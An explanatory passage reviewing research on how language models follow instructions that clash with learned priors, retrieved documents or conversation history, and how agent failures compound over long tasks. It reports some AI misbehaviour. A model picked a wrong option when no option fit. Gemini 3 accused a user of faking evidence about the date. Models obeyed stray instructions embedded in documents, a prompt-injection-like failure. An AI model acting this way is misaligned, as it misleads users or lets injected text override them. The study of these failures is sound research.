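In English, reasoning raises the total by 14 points but lowers the score for question correction by 29. That score also falls in Chinese, and in both languages for Qwen3-30B-A3B. This drop has little effect on the English total because only 45 of the 506 questions are of that type.

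In one of these questions, a full cup weighs 150 grams, and it weighs 100 grams after someone pours out two thirds of the water. The water originally weighed 75 grams, as does the empty cup, but the options are 25, 35, 45 and 55. Claude Opus 4 calculated 75, identified it as missing from the options, and chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value". Training on problems that always have a correct option may teach reasoning models to pick one even when none is correct. Reasoning does not inevitably lead to this error, since o3 scored 56.7 on these questions and GPT-5 scored 60.0.

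Some failures on the test have little to do with habit. When asked to put three typos in a sentence, Claude Opus 4 put in four, which is a counting error rather than reluctance to misspell. When the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and kept the best, four of five models scored close to or above 90. The models can therefore follow most of these instructions some of the time, although judging 32 answers per question also made it more likely that the judges would pass a wrong one by mistake.

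The researchers concede that the instructions need not be useful in practice, and compare them to puzzles in an IQ test. They report no human scores. Many people would probably find it hard to write ten tips as one block of prose without mistakes, so a score of 75 is not necessarily worse than a person's.

*Seed2.0*, ByteDance Seed's February 2026 model announcement, reports later scores. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.9, Gemini 3 Pro 79.6, Seed2.0 Pro 78.9, Claude Opus 4.5 72.4 and GPT-5.2 72.3. Google's models had improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 70.6 in English and 74.5 in Chinese, while OpenAI's scores had not clearly changed since GPT-5. ByteDance Seed helped create the test, and its table does not separate the languages or the types of question. It later added results for newer models, such as GPT-5.4, but not for this test.

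### Instructions against the conversation so far

A model can also fail to follow an instruction when it appears to have broken that instruction earlier in the conversation. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told 13 models to give a fixed answer, such as "USA", to every question. They then added 1 to 50 exchanges in which the assistant appeared to answer "EU" every time, asked one more question, and checked which answer the model gave.

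Models followed the instruction between 1% of the time (Qwen3-235B-A22B) and 99% (Llama 3.3 70B), averaged over all conversation lengths and all five fixed answers. The range was narrower, from 4% to 70%, when the instruction called for a full reply, such as a translation into Russian after a series of translations into French. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, followed 49% of the fixed-answer instructions and 67% of those that called for a full reply.

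These rates were not closely related to scores on two standard benchmarks, one of difficult science questions and one of instruction-following. For fixed answers, neither correlation was statistically significant. For full replies, the correlation with the instruction-following benchmark was 0.55, which narrowly missed significance. With only 13 models, a correlation has to be about that large to be significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship, but it does show that a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model will follow instructions that contradict its learned expectations.

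The earlier replies are part of the prompt rather than a learned prior, but some of the instructions came in opposite pairs, which do show the influence of training. Models told to answer "I love being helpful" after a history of "I hate being helpful" replies complied 32% of the time, compared with 18% when the two sentences were swapped. The gap was 10 points for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat". Across both pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of the instructions that agreed with its training and 6% of those that did not.

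Reasoning raised the share of full-reply instructions that GPT-5.2 followed from 57% to 92%, and the share that the open model Hermes-4 70B followed from 4% to 60%. Even so, Hermes-4 sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then wrote the other one. Asking a model in advance is an unreliable way to find out what it will do. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the fixed-answer instructions about 14% of the time, but it followed them 93% of the time.

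Camassa and Shiller acknowledge that the set-up is artificial. The user never objects to the wrong answers, so a model might reasonably infer that the user no longer minds. Real conversations contain replies the model wrote itself, and these can also hurt performance. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini succeeded at the final step of 90% of 48 tasks when the conversation omitted its earlier replies, and 69% when it included them. Mistral-7B fell from 35% to 6%. A third model, Llama-4 Scout, also did worse, but the difference could be due to chance. All three are well behind current models. If the effect persists in newer ones, starting a new conversation and restating the instruction should work better than repeating it in the old one.

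Conflict with a prior is only one reason models miss instructions in long conversations. *ComplexIF* (2026) tests models on many requirements spread over several turns, and most of these requirements need not contradict anything a model has learned. The 14 models tested met 37.5% of the individual requirements on average, and only two, both Gemini models, met more than half.

### Documents that contradict stored facts

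Many applications search a collection of documents and place the results in the prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. It is most useful when the model's stored knowledge is missing or out of date. If a shop has cut its refund period from 30 days to 14, a model that learned the old figure has to use the new one from the prompt instead.

Models of 2025 followed instructions that contradicted their learned expectations fairly well when the instructions were explicit. One counterfactual question in *Inverse IFEval* includes a passage that names H. G. Wells as the author of *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and the model must answer only from the passage without correcting it. On the English counterfactual questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 85.2 and o3 scored 82.1, while the lowest score was 45.7. These scores mix two skills, because this question type also includes tasks such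 as adding the letter "b" to the end of every word.

Without an explicit instruction, the result depends on the model and on how the prompt presents the claim. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gave models statements that contradicted their stored knowledge, both before and after instruction tuning. Most followed the statements at least as often before tuning as after, with Qwen3-8B a notable exception. Tuning made a small Llama 3 model less responsive to how certain a speaker sounded but more responsive to the evidence the speaker cited. Pandere and colleagues' results with false claims, described earlier, also showed less reliance on the prompt after tuning.

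Following the document isn't always the right policy. Suppose a document is right with probability *d* and the model's memory with probability *m*, that their errors are independent, and that exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the document is:

P(document right) = d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + m(1 − d)]

With invented figures for three situations, this gives:

| Situation | Document right (*d*) | Memory right (*m*) | Chance the document is right when they disagree |
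|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's current policy, recently changed | 95% | 40% | 97% |
| A careful reference work on an ordinary fact | 95% | 90% | 68% |
| An unchecked web page on a famous fact | 60% | 99% | 1.5% |

A model that always followed the document would do well in the first situation and badly in the last. An instruction to use only the documents makes clear which source the model should follow, but the model's own knowledge then no longer protects it against false documents.

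The false claim may also come from the user. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured accuracy when users pressed models to go against the evidence, and found that accuracy did not improve steadily with model size. The smallest Gemma 3 model scored 54.2% in one setting whether or not the user claimed authority. Several medium-sized models did much worse under that pressure, and some larger ones partly recovered. The smallest model's unchanged score may reflect insensitivity to what the user said rather than good judgment.

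### Dates, contracts and software

Some of the best-known real-world cases concern the date. In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot for cinema times for the new *Avatar* film. The chatbot insisted that it was still 2022 and that the film had not come out. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that Gemini 3 denied that it was 2025 and accused him of faking the evidence he showed it. It acknowledged the date once he turned on its search tool.

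A model learns only from text written before its training cutoff, so that text treats an earlier year as the present. These incidents are anecdotes and don't show how often models dispute the date. They also began as context–memory conflicts, since neither user initially told the model to assume a particular year. Developers can avoid most of the problem by stating the date in the prompt and telling the model to rely on it.

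Contracts often give ordinary words special meanings. One might define "month" as 30 days and require three months' notice. Notice given on 1 July would then expire 90 days later, on 29 September, but a model that uses the ordinary meaning will answer 1 October. For notice given on 1 January, both meanings lead to 1 April, except in a leap year. The January example is therefore a congruent item, and a lawyer who tested the model only on it would miss the error. The tests of redefined constants and words involve the same kind of conflict, but they use short, artificial prompts, so we can't infer from them how often models misread real contracts.

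Programmers meet the problem when a software library changes. The tests with swapped Python functions were an extreme version of this, and they used models from 2023. More recently, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) studied renamed services in *MultiVerse*, a test of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) that simulates 35 services, including Gmail and Slack. In a pilot study with three models from late 2025, they replaced the services' names with invented ones, so that Gmail became "gridwell_mail". Success rates did not change significantly.

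This result is mildly reassuring, but only the functions' names were new. The functions still took the same inputs and did the same things, so what the models had learned about Gmail still helped. A harder test would keep a function's familiar name but change its behavior. Programmers face this situation when an update changes a default setting.

### When a prior protects the user

If a customer asks a shop's AI assistant to send a parcel to "Pairs, France", the assistant should read this as Paris. It can make this correction because of the same prior that can make it fail to copy a misspelled sentence exactly.

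Models also need to ignore some instructions. A document may contain an editor's note or a line copied from a web form that reads like a command but has nothing to do with the user's request. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called DistractionIF. The model has to carry out one task, such as translation, on a text that contains three stray instructions, such as "Output as JSON". It passes only if it does the task, ignores all three stray instructions and keeps the right format.

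Larger models did worse. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models without reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). This resembles the decline at larger scales on the Prompt Injection task from the Inverse Scaling Prize. No model, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, was fully reliable.

Reasoning made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters perform worse, perhaps because it gave the notes more opportunity to influence their answers. It helped three models with a *mixture-of-experts* design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Su and colleagues caution that they could not separate the effect of this design from that of model size.

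To look for a cause, they compared each model's *perplexity* on two responses to the same prompt, a correct one and one that obeyed the stray instructions. Perplexity is higher for text to which a model assigns lower probability. The second response had 2.24 times the perplexity of the first in the smallest model, but only 1.30 times in the 32-billion-parameter model. The logarithm of this ratio, roughly a log-probability margin per token, falls from 0.81 to 0.26.

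Su and colleagues conclude that larger models distinguish less sharply between the two responses. However, the distracted responses all came from the largest Qwen3 model, and the other large models in that family may assign them higher probability partly because they write in a similar way. The perplexity ratio also probably captures only part of what determines the pass rate. Rewarding Qwen3-8B for ignoring stray instructions raised its pass rate from 54% to 66% when the task and text came in one message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the task came in the application's standing instructions, but the ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51.

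The model's scores on two ordinary instruction-following tests rose slightly after the retraining. A model can therefore learn to ignore stray instructions without becoming worse at following its user's instructions, at least on the kinds of text used in this study.

### Why one compliance rate is not enough

A test made up only of deliberate oddities rewards a model for taking everything literally. Suppose two models each receive 100 requests in which the odd detail is intended and 100 in which it is an accident, such as a typo or a leftover note:

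| Invented model | Follows intended oddities | Follows accidental ones | Handles correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Discerning | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The literal model has the higher compliance rate, but it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of request. If we analyse these figures like the acceptance rates in the belief-bias studies, its d′ is 0, compared with about 2.6 for the discerning model. Making a model generally more obedient only moves its threshold for complying. To serve users better, it has to identify which details they meant. The right threshold also depends on the job, because a novelist's editor sees more deliberate misspellings than a parcel company does.

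Models with similar total scores can have very different strengths. In *Inverse IFEval*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 64.6 overall in English and Claude Opus 4 scored 67.2. GPT-OSS-120B was much better at pointing out faulty questions (65.9 against 29.6), while Claude Opus 4 was much better at giving wrong answers on request (90.3 against 32.6). Someone choosing a model to check exam papers would care about only the first ability.

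A model that is unsure what the user meant can ask, but getting it to ask at the right times is difficult. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that a prompt telling models to flag contradictory instructions made them do so, but also made them ask for clarification when there was no contradiction. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents often asked too little. On tasks that depended on information only the user had, such as a preferred time for dinner, agents finished 29.5% of attempts without any reply from the user. Fewer than 5% of those attempts succeeded, compared with about half of the attempts in which the user replied. Models of 2026 differ greatly in this respect, with GPT-6 Astra getting a reply in 96.2% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%.

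### Small failure rates over long tasks

Yang and colleagues also provide the best evidence on how agents of late 2026 follow instructions that depart from their usual behaviour. They tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on 396 tasks. About half of the tasks included extra instructions on how to act. For example, an agent asked to rearrange a family dinner by email also had to send a text message and sign both in a particular way. In 30.6% of the failed attempts at tasks with extra instructions, the agent achieved the right result but broke an instruction.

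Agents most often violated instructions about the content and format of replies, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow. They fail more often on these tasks than in everyday use, because the people who wrote the tasks added instructions until a strong model failed.

The shortest successful solution on record is not the issue in such work so much as the number of chances to slip: the model solutions had a median of 17 actions. If an agent fails to follow an instruction at each step with probability *f*, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without a failure is:

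P(no failure) = (1 − f)^n

| Failure rate per step | 17 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 84.3% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 41.8% | 0.6% |

A model that follows an instruction 99% of the time looks reliable in a single exchange, but it would break the instruction at least once in nearly two thirds of 100-step tasks.

The calculation assumes that a failure is equally likely at every step of every task, whatever happened before. But failures caused by priors are probably concentrated in tasks where an instruction contradicts a strong habit. If a tenth of tasks contain such an instruction, and the agent breaks it at 10% of steps but makes no errors in the other tasks, the average failure rate is still 1% per step. However, about 90% of 100-step tasks then finish without a failure, instead of 36.6%, and almost every task with the difficult instruction contains at least one.

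Repeated runs in *MultiVerse* show this kind of clustering. Agents succeeded in 49.2% of attempts on average. If every attempt had been an independent draw with that probability, they would have succeeded three times out of three in about 12% of cases (0.492³), but they did so in 32.9%. Some combinations of agent and task were therefore much more reliable than others, so a user can't estimate the risk for a particular task from an average score. Running the same agent again is also a weaker check than it would be if attempts were independent.

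The formula also assumes that failures cannot be corrected. An agent that reviews its work can add a missing signature to a draft, but not to an email it has already sent. A failure that stays in the conversation may also make similar failures more likely, as the invented replies did in Camassa and Shiller's experiment. That would not change the chance of completing a task without any failures, but more steps would go wrong after the first failure.
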